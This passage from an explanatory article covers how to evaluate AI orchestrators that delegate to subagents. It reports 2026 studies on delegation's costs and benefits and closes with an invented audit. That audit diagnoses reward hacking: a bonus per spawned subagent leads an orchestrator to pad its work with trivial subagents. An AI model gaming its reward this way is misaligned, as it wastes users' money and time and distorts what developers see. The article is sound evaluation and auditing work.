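If the single agent does as well with the same number of tokens, dividing the work isn't improving the answers. It may still save time, which a second comparison can test by giving both systems equal time. If the orchestrator does better with equal time but only matches the single agent with equal tokens, it is worth paying for only when the user is in a hurry.

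### Changing the task and grading the pieces

A good orchestrator delegates selectively. To test this, evaluators can compare its behavior on two sets of tasks of similar length, one where the tasks split into independent pieces, like the company table, and one where every step needs the result of the one before. Heavy parallel delegation on both sets suggests that the orchestrator delegates out of habit, and none on either suggests that it has collapsed into working serially. Difficulty is a poor guide to whether a task can be divided. Li and colleagues point out that a task may be harder because one central component takes more effort, which doesn't add independent pieces.

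*MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation in office work, makes the comparison more precise by recording in advance what delegation each task should need. For a literature review, the annotators expected one round of subagents to research five separate topics. A DeepSeek model did this, then spawned a sixth subagent to produce the Word document, which the orchestrator could have written itself. On one task with needless delegation, the orchestrator took 63 steps, while a single agent needed 25 critical steps. Such annotations are opinions about the best plan, and an orchestrator may find a better one, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the delegation was wrong, but it is a reason to run the other checks.

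Finally, people or a judge model who can see the whole task can grade a random sample of subtasks for difficulty and relevance. *SwarmBench* has a suitable rubric, which covers whether each subtask is concrete, bounded and actionable, and whether the structure of the task justifies the number of helpers. Overlapping responsibilities and vague assignments such as "check this" lower the score. Difficulty is easy to test directly by having the orchestrator do a sample of the subtasks itself and counting how many it finishes in one or two steps.

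### What studies of deployed agents found in 2026

Several studies have run parts of these checks on commercial models. Benchek and colleagues tested eight models in two harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step). One was a plain loop without subagents, and the other allowed subagents that could read files but not write them. With subagents allowed, Claude Fable 5 spawned them in 89% of its attempts, 4.9 per task on average. It scored 0.8 points lower than in the plain loop, which is well within the noise.

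The other models followed no clear pattern. GLM-5.2 delegated nearly as often as Fable, and its score changed by less than a point. Grok 4.5 delegated in 69% of attempts and gained 7.5 points, the only significant change. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 delegated in only 12–13% of attempts. Benchek and colleagues conclude that delegation looks more like a trait of the model than a way of raising scores. However, the second harness also blocked repeated calls and checked tool-call arguments, so the change in score combines several effects. It also doesn't measure whether subagents saved time.

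Li and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by switching subagents on and off within the same product. They gave 354 programming tasks to Codex (running GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) and Kimi Code (Kimi K3). The 2,124 runs cost about $20,800. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent fully solved, first without subagents and then with them.

| Benchmark | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
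|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fix one issue) | 71.0 → 71.0 | 83.0 → 59.0 | 77.0 → 59.0 |
| RepoZero (rewrite code in another language) | 40.0 → 40.7 | 42.7 → 26.7 | 37.3 → 38.7 |
| NL2Repo (build a project from a description) | 34.6 → 57.7 | 57.7 → 65.4 | 57.7 → 46.2 |
| LoopsBench (long, connected development work) | 21.4 → 25.0 | 7.1 → 21.4 | 25.0 → 25.0 |

On a fifth benchmark, no agent fully solved any task. Across all tasks, Claude Code and Kimi Code did significantly worse with subagents, and Codex's small gain was not significant. Subagents helped most on the longest work, where the share of tests passed rose for all three agents. Those gains come from few tasks, though. LoopsBench contributed 28, so Claude Code's improvement amounts to four tasks.

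The agents delegated more on harder tasks, but they still created an average of 6.69 subagents for easy ones, compared with 7.53 for medium and 15.84 for hard. Token use was 1.41 to 3.31 times as high with subagents, depending on the agent. Average running time also rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of agent and benchmark. Among the 366 cases that an agent solved both with and without subagents, the run with subagents finished sooner in 28%, and at least a fifth sooner in 13%.

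Li and colleagues also read all 1,062 runs with subagents and found coordination failures in 650. The most common failure was launching so much parallel work that too little time remained for the essential part. In one attempt to rebuild a log-highlighting program, Kimi Code had 17 subagents investigate the program's behaviour and none write any code. A chart of active subagents would have made the run look highly parallel, but the main agent was still planning the program when the run ended, and the result passed none of the 785 tests.

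Where subagents did help, they worked on separate parts, tried alternative solutions or checked the main agent's work. On one project, eight subagents handled supporting files and checks while the main agent wrote the central algorithm. The time fell from 734 to 468 seconds, and every test still passed.

Most of these comparisons use one run per task and setting, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Codex solved 71 of the 100 SWE-bench tasks with subagents and 71 without, but in each setting it solved nine tasks that it failed in the other. Li and colleagues see these differences as a sign of complementary abilities, but repeated runs in the same setting might well have differed about as often.

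*SINGULARITY-BENCH* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested two agents with optional and then mandatory delegation. The task was to use 12 hours and four GPUs to build software that serves a large language model to users, and the score was simulated income per GPU-hour. When subagents were optional, neither agent started any. GPT-6.1 Sol repeatedly reminded itself not to use them unless asked. The researchers then required at least five subagent tasks.

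| Agent | Income alone | Income with required subagents | Cost alone | Cost with required subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 9.70 | 2.09 | $43 | $70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7.31 | 10.32 | $56 | $102 |

GPT-6.1 Sol gave 18 subagents small tasks and kept the GPUs for itself, so they mostly couldn't test what they wrote. Coordination took up about 28% of the main agent's tool calls, and it completed 8 full test runs, compared with 21 when it worked alone. Subagents accounted for about two-thirds of the cost, and much of what they produced, including 81 files of notes, was not included in the finished server. Opus 5.5 started six subagents and gave those working on GPU code a GPU each.

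Zhou and colleagues conclude that how work is divided matters more than whether delegation is compulsory. This is plausible given their logs, but each income figure comes from one run. Opus 5.5 earned more working alone at lower reasoning effort (11.07) than it did with subagents, and GPT-6.1 Sol's solo runs at lower effort ranged from 1.55 to 6.29. Differences between runs could therefore explain much of both changes in income. The wasted output is better evidence because the researchers could trace it directly.

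*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested GLM 5.2 on 14 machine-learning competitions, for 24 hours at a time. A single agent reached medal level in 55.7% of cases (95% interval 48.2 to 62.9). With subagents enabled and their use encouraged, the figure was 45.2% (38.1 to 54.8). The intervals overlap, so this doesn't prove that subagents hurt performance, but there is no sign that they helped. Both versions had the same time and the same single GPU, which limits how much parallel work can help when most of the waiting is for models to train.

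### Habit, prompt or harness?

If training rewarded an orchestrator for spawning subagents, one would expect it to delegate often without improving results. None of these studies shows that such a reward caused this pattern, and other explanations fit as well.

Prompts strongly influence how a model delegates, so an auditor should try changing the prompt before attributing a delegation problem to the reward. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's June 2025 account of its research system, in which early agents made errors such as "spawning 50 subagents for simple queries". Anthropic addressed these errors mainly by rewriting the prompts. This doesn't show where the behaviour came from, since an instruction can restrain a habit whether or not training caused it.

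Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* also tells users that having ten or more files to explore, or three or more independent pieces of work, is a strong signal to use subagents. An agent given a task with ten short files may delegate needlessly because it is following such advice.

The harness can matter just as much. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, where users neither asked for subagents nor forbade them, Claude Opus 5 never delegated. When Li and colleagues switched on Claude Code's workflow mode, the same model created an average of 134 subagents per task on the hardest LoopsBench work. The tasks differ greatly, but the mode probably explains much of the difference. Fable delegated in 44% of its runs in the overclaiming study and 89% in the accounting study, so even a model's own tendency to delegate depends on the setting.

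The design of the spawning tool affects timing too. Codex can launch a subagent from a single assignment and carry on working, and its first subagent typically started 4% of the way into a run. Claude Code and Kimi Code prepare a whole workflow or batch first, and their first subagents typically started at 22% and 26%, respectively. Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026) compared two harnesses on the same 22 tasks and six models in *The Harness Effect*. The newer harness, which their company sells, used 38% fewer tokens at about the same quality. Only that harness offered delegation, which was reliable on just the two strongest models.

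Another possible cause is imitation of a teacher that delegates freely. With so many possible causes, changes between versions of a model are hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026), Opus 4.7 spawns fewer subagents by default than Opus 4.6, and users who want more should ask for them. A different reward, different examples or different default instructions may explain the change. Zhang notes that the public documents on Codex and Claude Code describe how their agents work together but don't disclose whether they were trained to do so with reinforcement learning. An outsider who doesn't know the reward can establish that delegation is needless but seldom why it happens. Developers can learn more by retraining the model without the bonus.

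### One audit, from symptom to verdict

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer trained an orchestrator with a bonus for every subagent it spawned, and removed the bonus at step 500 of 800. Users complain about the cost. The average of 7.7 subagents per attempt seems reasonable, so the developer separates the results by kind of task. Every step uses about the same number of tokens, and score differences of 0.01 are within the noise.

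| Measurement | Company tables | Chained questions | Long documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subagents per attempt | 14 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Score as trained | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Score with spawning disabled | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Score with a hand-written division | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Critical path as trained | 46 | 34 | 90 |
| Critical path with spawning disabled | 110 | 30 | 90 |
| Critical path with a hand-written division | 46 | 33 | 40 |

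On the chained questions, all nine subagents are needless. Disabling them leaves the score unchanged and shortens the critical path by four steps.

Delegation clearly helps, but the training curves look suspicious. Between training steps 200 and 500, the number of subagents rose from 4 to 14 and total work rose from 110 to 190 steps, while the critical path stayed at 46 steps and the score rose only from 0.78 to 0.80.

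The developer drops the reports one at a time. Four subagents each search for ten companies. When one of their reports is dropped, either the score falls by about 0.11 or the orchestrator repeats the search and delivers the table 20 to 36 steps later. Dropping any one of the other ten reports seems to make no difference in a handful of reruns. But dropping all ten together lowers the score by 0.02 over several hundred reruns, and the developer traces this to a subagent that looks up which currency each company uses. In one table out of ten, that subagent prevents an error that would spoil the whole revenue column. The remaining nine subagents count rows, sort names and confirm that the companies exist, and graders who see the full task mark this work as trivial. These nine use 8 steps each, or 72 of the 190 steps.

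A single agent allowed the same 190 steps scores 0.79 on the tables by searching and then checking its own work. The useful subagents therefore save a lot of time but hardly improve the answer, so a user who can wait doesn't need them.

To find the cause, the developer first removes a sentence in the prompt that encourages parallel work. The count on the tables falls from 14 to 13. The developer then takes the model saved at step 200 and trains it for another 300 steps without the bonus. The count settles at 5, and on the chained questions it stays below 1. The bonus, not the prompt, produced the padding, so this is reward hacking.

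On the long documents, the orchestrator has the opposite fault of delegating too little. It used about six subagents per document until the bonus ended, and then almost none, because its instructions to them were poor. This is a serial collapse, since the hand-written division scores 0.12 higher and takes fewer than half as many steps.

The two faults need different fixes. A small penalty on total work would discourage the padding. For the documents, the developer should train the model on examples of well-divided work before resuming reinforcement learning. Restoring the old bonus would bring the document subagents back, but it would also bring back the reward for counting rows.
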